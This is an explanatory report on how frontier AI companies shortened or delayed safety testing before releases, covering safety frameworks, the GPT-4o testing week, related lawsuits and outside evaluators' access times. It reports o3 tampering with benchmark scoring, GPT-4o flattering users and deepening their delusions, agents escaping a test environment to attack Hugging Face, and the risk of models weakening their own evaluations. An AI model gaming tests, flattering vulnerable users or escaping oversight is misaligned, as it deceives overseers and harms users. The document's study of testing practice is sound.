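# Reports of shortened safety testing before AI model releases, and what they show

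## How a model is tested before release, and what companies promised

Pre-deployment testing is the safety testing a developer does on an AI model before customers or the public can use it. Testers check whether the model can do something dangerous, such as help an amateur make a biological weapon, and whether it behaves badly in ordinary use. This testing matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at the time of their release, because nobody can predict everything a new one can do.

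Since 2024, employees, outside testers, journalists and lawmakers have reported that leading AI companies shortened safety tests to meet launch dates, published the results after release, or released models despite internal warnings. The companies have replied to many of the reports, and some have held models back. To judge the reports and the companies' responses, readers need to know something about what happens in the last weeks before a launch and what the companies had promised to do during that time.

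### From late training to launch

A developer builds a large language model in two broad stages. During pretraining, the model learns from vast amounts of text. During post-training, the developer turns it into an assistant, which includes training it to refuse harmful requests. The developer saves versions of the model throughout, called checkpoints or snapshots, and any of them may differ from the version customers get. Some versions exist for testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards. Anthropic ran its tests on the final snapshots unless it stated otherwise.

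Testers want a version without safeguards because a model that refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen may still be able to, and someone who stole the model could remove the refusals. Anthropic warned in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) that tests on commercial models could miss a dangerous ability for this reason.

Developers can start automated tests early because they can rerun them on each new checkpoint. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, two models from April 2025, describes giving the models sets of harmful requests and using a grading program to mark each answer as safe or unsafe. On a deliberately difficult set, o3 scored 0.92 and o4-mini 0.90, where 1 would mean no unsafe answers. Such scores are easy to compare across models but can be based on few prompts. For example, o4-mini's score of 0.93 for extremist propaganda came from 30 prompts, of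 which it refused 28. Other automated tests measure dangerous abilities, for instance with hacking puzzles. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for running these in stages, with a quick multiple-choice test first and a fuller one only if the model did well.

Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt by people, often specialists in biology or computer security, to make the model misbehave. It produces a record of failures and the prompts that caused them, which the developer can train against or turn into new automated tests. In a safety update for the AI summit in Seoul, OpenAI (2024) described using weaknesses in earlier checkpoints to build tests for later ones. Red-teamers may therefore see several versions of one model. For part of its work on o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI showed red-teamers unlabelled answers from older models and near-final checkpoints side by side. It supplied more than one checkpoint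 over the period and pooled the ratings, so the published result covers a mixture of versions.

Elicitation means finding out the most a model can do, by prompting it better, giving it tools or training it further. When a model fails a hacking test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have tried hard enough to bring it out. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that no method could truly put an upper bound on a generative model's abilities, so it treated a model as having any ability that someone could bring out with further work costing less than 1% of the original training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) likewise called for tests on versions fine-tuned for a particular misuse, with no safeguards in place. Anthropic expected serious evaluations to be "very time consuming", since they would probably require fine-tuning.

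Outside evaluators, such as the research nonprofit METR and the government-run UK AI Security Institute, test models independently of the developer. They write their own findings, but the public often reads these first in the developer's summary. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) found that outsiders have typically tested checkpoints through an external interface, with no access to the company's live internal systems. It also found that companies' current rules attach conditions to outside testing. Anthropic and Google DeepMind use outside testers "as appropriate", and OpenAI does so "when available and feasible". According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), access to non-public information usually depends on an individually negotiated contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and which gives the developer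 substantial influence over the assessment's timing, scope and publication.

The results then go to an internal committee for advice, which at OpenAI is the Safety Advisory Group. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, the group made a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decided, and the board of directors could reverse the decision. OpenAI added that its leadership could also decide without the group, which had no power to "filibuster". Anthropic's 2023 policy assigned one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, to make sure the company carried out its commitments and to report any shortcomings to the board every quarter. At the end of this stage, executives launch the model, delay it or restrict who may use it.

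The last product is the system card, or model card, in which a company reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's September 2026 card is more than 200 pages long. The reporting lag is the number of days from a model's public release to the publication of its system card.

A developer can do much of this work before the model is finished. Staff can write test questions, recruit experts, agree contracts with outside evaluators and try everything out on early checkpoints. The rest has to wait for a model close to its final form. A refusal score means little until the developer has finished the refusal training. Experts cannot attack safeguards that do not exist yet, and Anthropic's 2023 policy required harmlessness training and misuse detection to be in place when they did so. Anthropic also pointed out that even tests of raw ability can come out too low on a half-trained model,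 because later fine-tuning may add to its abilities. The committee, too, has to wait for the results.

The testing window is the time between testers receiving a near-final model and the decision to launch it. If training runs two weeks late and the launch date doesn't change, the window is two weeks shorter.

### The companies' own safety frameworks

A safety framework is a set of rules a company publishes about which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic published the earliest of the three described here, on 19 September 2023. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The company promised to test for the next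 level every three months and after every fourfold rise in effective compute, roughly the computing power a model would have needed without improvements in training methods. The tests were meant to trigger early, leaving a sixfold margin in effective compute before the real danger point, so that a model that narrowly missed the trigger would be tested again, at four times the compute, before reaching that point. If a model triggered the tests before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training or delay the launch. It also promised to publish model cards for significant new models and to share test results publicly "after model deployment where possible", sometimes with a delay.

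OpenAI's framework followed on 18 December 2023. The company would grade each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and the ability to act autonomously. It would do so before, during and after training, and again whenever effective compute more than doubled. It would grade the model with and without safeguards, and release it only if the grade with safeguards was medium or lower. If that grade was critical, it would stop developing the model.

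Google DeepMind (2024) announced version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024 and called it exploratory. The framework defined Critical Capability Levels, points at which a model could pose heightened risk without extra protection, for autonomy, biological weapons, hacking and AI research itself. The company was "aiming" to run early-warning tests at every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning, and to have the whole scheme working by early 2025. If a model reached a warning level before protections were ready, the company would pause release or development, or add further checks to ensure that no model with a critical ability was released unprotected. The framework included no promise to publish test results.

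All three companies have since revised these rules. The original versions scheduled tests according to growth in computing power and the calendar, but none specified how many days testers should have with a finished model. Anthropic came closest, expecting world-class experts to spend "at least many dozens of hours" per topic red-teaming models at ASL-3, the next level up.

### What the companies promised governments

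On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces the full text. The companies committed to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" for all major public releases of new models within scope, with significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, the control of physical systems, self-replication, and bias. They also committed to publish reports "for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include the safety evaluations they had run, the model's significant limitations, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

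The companies committed to less on timing than the publicity suggested. The White House announcement, which the policy archive AGORA holds as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, puts the testing "before their release", but the detailed red-teaming commitment omits those words and the reporting commitment has no deadline. The July commitments also applied only to models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. The White House (2023) added eight more companies that September, and the text they signed, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best. Under either wording, a company could release a smaller, cheaper model to millions of people without having to report on it.

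The second set of promises dates from 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit; the UK government later added more names. The text, also held in AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits signatories to assess a model's risks "including before deploying that model or system" and to consider the results of outside evaluators "as appropriate". They would set thresholds beyond which a severe risk was intolerable, go ahead only if they themselves judged that the remaining risk would stay below those thresholds, and in the extreme case not develop or deploy the model at all. Each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, and be open about how it implemented the framework, except where disclosure would increase risk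 or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They also affirmed, as current best practice, red-teaming and public reporting of what their models can and cannot do.

Neither set of commitments included a minimum testing time, a deadline for the report on a given model, or a penalty. The Associated Press reported on the first day that the White House commitments did not detail who would hold the companies accountable, in a story PBS carried as *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023). OpenAI came closest to a promise about time in its Seoul update, which said it would need to "introduce additional time for safety testing before major launches" but gave no figure. A company could therefore halve its testing, or publish a system card a month late, without clearly breaking its word to either government. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier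 Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve companies, found that the commitments in the frameworks that followed Seoul were so vague that it was difficult to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would score 54%, three times the median.

None of these promises was an outside requirement, meaning a duty to test or report that the company did not write, cannot waive and can be penalised for breaking. The companies that signed the White House commitments intended them to last until regulation covered the same issues, and it now covers some of them.

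### Shortened windows, late reports and launch overrides

Complaints about rushed testing often run together three different events. The examples that follow are invented.

A company might plan four weeks of testing for a new model, finish training eighteen days late and keep the launch date, leaving the testers ten days. If they work through the weekend, complete every planned test, find nothing alarming and raise no objection, and the company publishes the system card on launch day, then only the testing time has changed. Whether that did any harm depends on what the testers would have done with the other eighteen days. Testing can be called "shortened" compared with the company's plan, its practice with earlier models or the time the testers say they need. Outsiders can seldom see the dates, so they depend on the company or someone who was there.

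Another company tests its model for six weeks, and its safety committee approves the release without dissent. The model goes on sale on 1 March, and the system card comes out on 26 March. This is a late report, with a reporting lag of 25 days, which anyone can calculate from the two public dates. The testing may have been excellent, but customers and researchers cannot check it until the card comes out.

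At a third company, testing lasts eight weeks and the card is ready for launch day. Three days before launch, the head of biological testing asks for two more weeks to look into a strange result, and the chief executive keeps the launch date. This is a launch override, meaning a decision to keep a release date despite a specific warning or a request for more time on safety grounds. The chief executive may prove right about the result, and rejecting the advice would not have broken the rules of a framework like OpenAI's from 2023. The evidence for such a decision is normally in internal messages and people's memories. The public learns of it through an anonymous source, a lawsuit or the company's own admission, though an allegation in a lawsuit has not yet been established in court.

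The three can occur together. A short testing window makes a tester more likely to ask for more time and the card less likely to be finished by launch day. But proving one does not prove another. A card can be late even if the tests were not rushed, and a company can publish a 200-page card on time even if a tester asked for two more weeks and did not get them.

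## Companies' own tests under a launch date: GPT-4o and later cases

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound, on 13 May 2024. It was the company's first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework published five months earlier. In July the Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the framework's tests into a single week to meet the launch date. The story, which the Sun Journal reprinted, drew on four anonymous sources. Three people familiar with the matter criticised the process, and a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team defended it. Lindsey Held, a company spokesperson, gave a statement under her own name.

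### The spring of 2024, step by step

OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date. In April the preparedness representative realised that testing time would be tight and spoke to senior executives, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. They agreed on a "fallback plan" to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the tests found anything alarming. The plan could have kept the newest version off the market, but it also protected the launch date, because OpenAI would have a model to launch either way.

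A few weeks before the launch, the team began "dry runs" so that everything would be ready "the moment we have the model", the representative said. It booked human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group to expect limited time to analyse the results.

Before testing of the model began, OpenAI invited employees to a launch party at one of its San Francisco offices. One critic complained that leaders had "planned the launch after-party" without yet knowing whether the model was safe. The invitation fits the critics' account that leaders treated the date as settled, but it is weak evidence on its own, because companies book venues early and the fallback plan meant some version of GPT-4o would probably launch anyway.

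The team then ran the evaluations in one week, despite complaints from employees. Some members of the safety team felt pressured to hurry. OpenAI kept the model's launch date but delayed some of its features. Held said the company had withheld some multimedia features "initially to continue our safety work". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, the voice function was delayed until the autumn because safety tests were still under way.

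### What the critics and the company agree on

The critics and the preparedness representative agree that the evaluations took a single week and that this was uncomfortably tight. The representative used the word "squeezed", called the approach "just not the best way to do it" and said the team was rethinking its whole method. Held conceded that the launch had been "stressful for our teams" and said the company had committed to allowing more time in future. People defending a company have little reason to invent such admissions, so the one-week figure is about as well established as newspaper reporting alone can make it.

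They disagree about whether a week was enough. "We basically failed at the process," said the critic who had complained about the party. The representative said the week was enough to complete the tests and denied that the team had skimped on them. Held said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process". These accounts could all be honest, because a team can finish every test on its list while some members still think the process failed. They may have expected the company to set the launch date based on the results, then seen it fit the testing to a date already set. Settling the disagreement would require lists of the tests OpenAI had planned and the tests it ran, and the Post had neither. OpenAI didn't publish GPT-4o's system card until August.

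Nobody quoted in the story said that GPT-4o was dangerous. Staff expected it to pass, but many were dismayed that the company treated its new protocol as an afterthought the first time it mattered. The case is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI released a model it believed to be unsafe, and much better evidence of how well the company followed its own rules under a launch deadline. The staff's expectation made it less likely that the short week of testing did any harm, but it did not justify the short week, because companies test frontier models precisely because such expectations may be wrong.

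The story is also narrower than many retellings suggest. The single week covered the evaluations for catastrophic risks, which OpenAI defined as those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch* (2024) left that qualification out of its headline, as others did later. Held said OpenAI had also carried out "extensive internal and external" tests to comply with its White House commitments. She gave no dates, so nobody outside the company can tell whether those tests lasted much longer than a week.

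The Post's evidence points to a shortened testing window, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI overrode safety objections to launch the model. Although employees complained about the pace, the newspaper did not report that anyone had asked for a specific extension and been refused, or had given a specific warning about the model. Plaintiffs suing OpenAI have since claimed that the company did override such objections.

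### How the lawsuits use the single week

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses them of unfair and deceptive trade practices, including offering a dangerous product "without adequate safety testing", and presents GPT-4o as the main example of rushed production. Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* on behalf of Michael Lines, a Californian, cites the same episode in a product-liability case. Lines, who has bipolar disorder, survived a suicide attempt in March 2025. He alleges that GPT-4o had spent weeks encouraging his delusion that he was Jesus Christ.

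Both complaints repeat what the Post reported and then add to it.

| Allegation | What the Post reported in 2024 | What the complaints add |
|---|---|---|
| The tests took one week | The same, for catastrophic-risk tests; critics and the team's representative agreed | No new evidence |
| GPT-4o needed months of testing | Staff complained about the compressed schedule | A comparison with GPT-4, in the Lines case |
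| OpenAI moved the launch forward to beat Google by a day | Leaders set a May date; nothing about Google | No source cited |
| Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time | Employees complained; nothing about Altman refusing a request | No source cited |

The last two allegations matter most. Lines's lawyers write that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in the year, but that Altman ordered a launch for 13 May after learning that Google would present its Gemini model on the 14th. If a court accepted this, and also found that he had refused his safety staff more time, the episode would be a launch override as well as a shortened window. Those findings would also mean that testing time was short because OpenAI moved the launch forward, rather than because it finished the model late.

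The allegations could still be true without citations. A complaint sets out what a plaintiff hopes to prove, and lawyers may hold evidence they have not yet shown. But Florida claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements. It pleads everything else "upon information and belief", meaning that it believes the allegations are true but doesn't claim to know this first-hand.

Florida's lawyers are selective on the points that do come from the Post. They cite Futurism, a technology site that covered the Post's story, for the party quotation. They write that several employees "reported" dismay at the treatment of the "vaunted new preparedness protocol", but that phrase was the journalists' own. They quote the representative's admission that the tests were "squeezed" but omit the fallback plan, the staff's expectation that the model would pass, and the representative's view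 that the week was sufficient.

Lines's lawyers offer more material, but much of it is not about the GPT-4o tests. They quote a tester who called the cut in testing time "reckless", and describe that person as involved in the GPT-4o process. The quotation comes from a Financial Times report of April 2025, eleven months after GPT-4o's launch, when OpenAI was about to release o3. They also cite a Bloomberg article from November 2023, six months before GPT-4o came out, to show that rushed launches had angered Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who left in May 2024. Finally, they compare the single week of testing for GPT-4o with more than six months of safety evaluation for GPT-4. These figures aren't comparable, because the week covers one set of tests under a framework that OpenAI had not yet written when it released GPT-4 in March 2023.

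The week of testing is also hard to connect to the injuries. The Preparedness Framework covered catastrophic risks from hacking, weapons, persuasion and autonomy. Lines and many of the other plaintiffs complain instead that the chatbot flattered distressed people and deepened their delusions over weeks of conversation. A second or third week of tests for help with bioweapons would probably not have found this behavior.

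The model also changed after its launch. According to the Lines complaint itself, OpenAI introduced the memory feature in September 2024 and updated GPT-4o in November and the following January, all before the conversations that led to his suicide attempt. Testers in May 2024 could not have examined these changes.

The plaintiffs partly answer this by arguing that OpenAI designed GPT-4o from the start to sound human and build attachment, and that it should have foreseen the effect on people with mental illness and tested for it. This argument is about which tests OpenAI ran, so it could succeed or fail regardless of whether a court found the single week long enough to test for catastrophic risks.

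### Where the cases stand

On 3 February 2026, a judge's order in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) combined twelve private cases into one proceeding. One of them is the case of Matthew Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. Lawyers for the first group of plaintiffs had asked to combine the cases, arguing that all their cases alleged a lack of "reasonable safety testing" and would need the same witnesses and documents. OpenAI supported the request, while Raine and another plaintiff opposed it. The judge paused the cases until a trial judge could take over.

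*Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reported in September that a federal judge had returned the Florida case against OpenAI to state court. On 28 September, the state's attorney general asked for an injunction without waiting for a trial, according to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026). *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reported that the injunction would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT.

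Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of making false claims about safety, and that insufficient testing between releases is part of that argument. The states share counsel and large passages of their complaints are identical, so the filings do not reflect separate investigations. On the same day, Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more private suits, which the group expects to join the California proceeding.

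The California order and the federal judge's decision settled where and how the cases would proceed, not whether OpenAI had tested GPT-4o properly. The litigation could still produce better evidence than journalists have obtained, because plaintiffs can demand internal messages and question witnesses under oath. For example, a message from a safety lead asking for two more weeks, with Altman's reply, would confirm or refute the most serious allegation.

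The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns how safely OpenAI ran its tests rather than how long they lasted. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also objects that OpenAI removes safeguards from its models during experiments. Testers have good reason to do that, but it makes the security of the test environment much more important. Longer testing in the same environment would have given the agents more chances to get out.

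### What companies have put in writing

Companies seldom write about time pressure in their own tests, and usually only briefly. OpenAI included a line about needing more testing time in its Seoul update, published the same month it launched GPT-4o. The line suggests that the company saw room for improvement, as does Held's later statement to the Post. Neither gave a number of days.

In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic admitted more specifically that staff under time pressure had used the model to debug its own evaluations. In an automated test, a program sets the model a task, gives it tools, records what it does and scores the result. Such programs often break. For example, a tool may stop responding halfway through a hacking task, and the program may then record a failure that had nothing to do with the model's ability. Someone has to find the fault, repair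 it and run the task again, and a capable coding model can do that faster than most engineers.

This is a problem because the model is then helping to test itself. A model with hidden aims could weaken a test on purpose, and an honest but mistaken repair could have the same effect. Engineers can guard against both by checking every change, but careful checking takes time, and the model was used to save time. OpenAI dealt with GPT-4o's tight schedule by booking people in advance. Two years later, Anthropic could get some of the extra labour from the model itself. This allows a company to run the same number of tests in fewer days, but its staff understand less of how the tests work.

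The admission is good evidence that Anthropic's testers were under time pressure, since it comes from the company itself. It is weak evidence about how Anthropic compares with its rivals, because each company chooses what to put in its system card, and one that hurried more could leave that out. It also does not prove that Anthropic shortened its testing window, because staff can feel pressed for time even in a long one.

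### Is a week short if the preparation took a month?

A testing window opens only when a near-final model arrives, so GPT-4o's catastrophic-risk testers had a window of about a week, which excludes the weeks of dry runs beforehand. Excluding them can seem unfair to OpenAI. A company that had the model for three weeks but spent the first two finding experts and repairing software would get no more testing done than one that rehearsed for a month and then ran all its tests in seven days.

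Preparation is most useful for work that people can do in parallel. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, expected its expert red-teamers to spend dozens of hours per topic. Three biologists each working a 40-hour week provide 120 hours, so a company that has booked enough people could meet a standard like that in a week. By this measure, the preparedness representative's claim that a week was sufficient is quite plausible.

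Other work must be done in order. When a model fails a task, testers have to work out why, change the prompt or train the model further, and try again. If each round takes two days, they can complete three rounds in a week, however many people are available and however well they have rehearsed. If the company changes the safeguards in response to a result, testers have to repeat the affected tests on the altered model. The advisory group goes last, and OpenAI's group knew in advance that it would have to work quickly.

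Calling the week short makes sense if the comparison is clear. It was apparently long enough for the tests OpenAI had lined up, but some staff thought it too short for the process they had expected. The representative said the team's reaction afterwards was "Let's not do it again." The fallback plan covered an alarming result, but the Post reported no plan for an unclear one. An unclear result would have required another week of work on the same model, which preparation in April could not have provided.

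## How much time outside testers get

OpenAI's own staff could rehearse for weeks before the final version of GPT-4o arrived. But outside evaluators get a model when the company chooses to share it, and they usually have to finish before a launch date the company sets. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing from months to days.

### The Financial Times report

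Cristina Criddle's story appeared on 11 April 2025, five days before OpenAI launched o3 and o4-mini. *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025) reproduces the text. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently had "just days" to evaluate the latest models. Some testers had less than a week with o3. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A person testing o3 complained that OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology was less important. People familiar with the matter blamed the shorter testing on competition from companies such as Meta, Google and xAI.

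OpenAI acknowledged that testing had become quicker, which it attributed to automated tests and other efficiencies. It said it tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". The specific figures, and the claim that the tests had become less thorough, come from people the newspaper did not name. Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, spoke on the record, but they discussed missing regulation and missing tests, not how long anyone had to test o3.

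Adler's complaint concerned OpenAI's promise to test versions of its models fine-tuned for a particular misuse, such as making a virus more transmissible. According to the Financial Times, the company had done this only in a limited way, with an older and weaker model, and had never reported such results for o1 or o3-mini. The work is expensive because it takes outside experts, special datasets, engineers and computing power. OpenAI replied that there was no agreed recipe for it. The o3 system card partly addresses the complaint by describing further training that produced a "helpful-only" version for OpenAI's tests. But training a model to stop refusing questions about viruses does not necessarily teach it more virology. A former employee also objected that OpenAI tested earlier checkpoints instead of the released models. OpenAI said the two were "basically identical".

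Articles in several outlets repeated the story within days, including *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) and Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. They had no sources of their own on o3, so they do not confirm the report. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* said that testers in general had "just days" with o3, although the Financial Times had said that *some* had less than a week. At least one outside evaluator, METR, had about two weeks or more.

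### Were GPT-4's six months normal?

GPT-4 was an unusual case, so its six months of testing are weak evidence of a standard that OpenAI later abandoned. It was the first model of its kind, and OpenAI had no established set of tests to run on it. The company relied heavily on individual experts, whom it began recruiting in August 2022.

Murgia interviewed more than a dozen of these roughly 50 experts for *OpenAI's red team* (2023). Each had spent between 10 and 40 hours testing the model over several months, and most of those interviewed had earned about $100 an hour. If all 50 tested for similar hours, they put in between 500 and 2,000 hours in total, at most about one person's working year. By comparison, ten people working full-time could put in 1,200 hours in three weeks. In *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023),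 Lauren Kahn, who studied military uses of AI, said she spent about ten hours directly testing the model, mostly in a version without safety training.

During the six months, OpenAI also retrained the model in response to the experts' findings, and the experts then tested it again. Kahn and other security testers saw its answers become considerably safer over the period. The testing window excludes rounds on versions that were not yet near-final, so it was shorter than six months by an unknown amount.

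The dangerous capabilities found after two months are harder to interpret. If a part-time expert found them, those two months might have included only a few hours of work, and a full-time team might have found them in a week. But some discoveries do depend on how much time passes. Andrew White, a chemical engineer, used GPT-4 to suggest a new nerve agent, then connected the model to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and the model found a place to make the compound. An expert may think of such a combination only after using a model for a while. The Financial Times did not say which capabilities its source meant or how anyone found them, so we can't tell from its report how long a test should last.

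GPT-4 is therefore a poor guide to how many days of testing a later model needs, but the o3 tester's complaint doesn't depend on that comparison. More capable models may need longer testing because they can do more harm and have more abilities to check, while automated tests and experience with earlier models may shorten the work. OpenAI's defence holds only if the time saved is greater than the time added, and neither the company nor its critics gave the newspaper figures that would show this.

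### What METR did with o3

METR's evaluation of o3 and o4-mini is the best documented case from the launch the Financial Times wrote about. According to OpenAI's system card, the work "spanned 15 days", but METR put it at three weeks. Fifteen working days make three weeks, which may explain the difference.

OpenAI gave METR earlier checkpoints of both models, some of its own test results, and help interpreting METR's findings. The company said in its reply to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that outside assessors received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. The system card mentions only earlier checkpoints for METR's tests.

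METR mainly wanted to know how much the models could do without human help. It gave them software tasks from the HCAST collection and research-engineering tasks from another collection, RE-Bench. It used the results to estimate each model's "time horizon", the length of task the model can complete half the time. The estimates were about an hour and a half for o3 and an hour and a quarter for o4-mini, both longer than METR had projected from earlier models.

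o3 also cheated. One RE-Bench task asks the model to make a piece of code for a graphics chip run faster. In 5 of 24 runs METR caught o3 successfully tampering with the scoring, for example by replacing the timer with one that always reported a very short time. METR gave successful cheats a score of zero, so it had to find them first. A cheat that it missed would have made o3 look more capable than it was.

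METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) explains how METR looked for cheating. On RE-Bench, it picked out suspiciously high scores and read those runs by hand, then read every run on the three groups of tasks where it had found cheating. Looking for high scores did not work on HCAST, where many tasks are pass or fail, so METR had another AI model read the transcripts and flag suspicious ones for people to check. It found cheating in 0.7% of HCAST runs. The rate on RE-Bench was more than 43 times as high, or about three runs in ten, and on one task o3 eventually tried to cheat in every run. METR suggested that the difference was partly because o3 could see the whole scoring program on RE-Bench.

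These counts are probably too low. METR had compared its two methods, a check on high scores and an AI monitor, on runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Together they found five real cases of cheating, but the check found only three of them and the monitor four.

METR published this account on 5 June, 50 days after the launch. By then it had also asked o3 ten times whether one of the model's own cheating plans followed the user's intentions, and o3 answered "no" every time. Instructions not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried them. In a separate pilot, OpenAI ran a METR-built detector on o3's private reasoning for 2,752 of METR's past queries and sent back 25 examples, which confirmed that the detector worked. These experiments required time, continued access and, for the last one, OpenAI's cooperation, but not a public release.

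METR did not think its results showed that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks, but it added two caveats, which TechCrunch quoted in *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's newest AI models*. METR had tested the model in "a relatively short time" and only with simple agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. It also expected that more effort to elicit the model's abilities would produce higher scores. Its estimates were therefore closer to a minimum than a maximum, which makes them less useful for ruling out a dangerous ability.

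The second caveat was that testing a model's capabilities before deployment is "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself". According to OpenAI's summary, METR thought that outsiders can give only limited assurances from tests on a fully trained model, and that it might also be necessary to test during development and check whether a model hides its abilities. More time would help with the first caveat but much less with the second, so METR's evaluation supports longer testing windows but not the idea that a long enough window would make a launch safe.

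### Access times from 2024 to 2026

Companies and evaluators sometimes disclose how long an outside test lasted. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects these statements from system cards and METR's reports. miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results, so individual entries could be wrong, although most include a quotation from the original document.

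Three kinds of evaluator appear most often in the table below. METR tests mainly for autonomy, and Apollo Research tests whether models deceive their developers or users. The third kind is government institutes, namely the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, which was the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) until 2025 and is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published joint results on OpenAI's o1 that they called preliminary and partial. A dash means that the detail is missing from the table's sources, not necessarily that the company withheld it.

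| Model and launch | Evaluator | Time | Version and kind of access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Unnamed outside groups | "A number of weeks" | One checkpoint; questions and answers only | miclchen |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Individual red-teamers | About 10 weeks before launch | Various snapshots | miclchen |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 12 days | — | miclchen |
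| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | — | miclchen |
| o1, December 2024 | US AISI and UK AISI | — | — | US AISI and UK AISI |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week | — | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint | METR |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" | Earlier checkpoints; some internal results | OpenAI |
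| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | Apollo Research | — | Early checkpoints and launch candidates | OpenAI |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | US AISI and UK AISI | — | Early checkpoints and launch candidates; for the UK, also early safeguards | OpenAI |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of work, starting 4 weeks before launch | Early checkpoints; sensitive company information | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days at most | Early snapshot | miclchen |
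| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo Research | Less than 1 week | — | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | At least one checkpoint | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | — | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | 1 week | — | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | — | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week | — | miclchen |
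| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | — | Two checkpoints, two days apart | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days | Two checkpoints | miclchen |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | — | — | OpenAI |

The table does not show a steady decline. Since September 2024, the stated periods have ranged from three working days to about four weeks. METR had 6 to 12 days with OpenAI's models in September 2024, about three weeks with o3 and GPT-5, and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The UK institute had about a week with two of Anthropic's models and three working days with a third, but three launches are too few to establish a trend.

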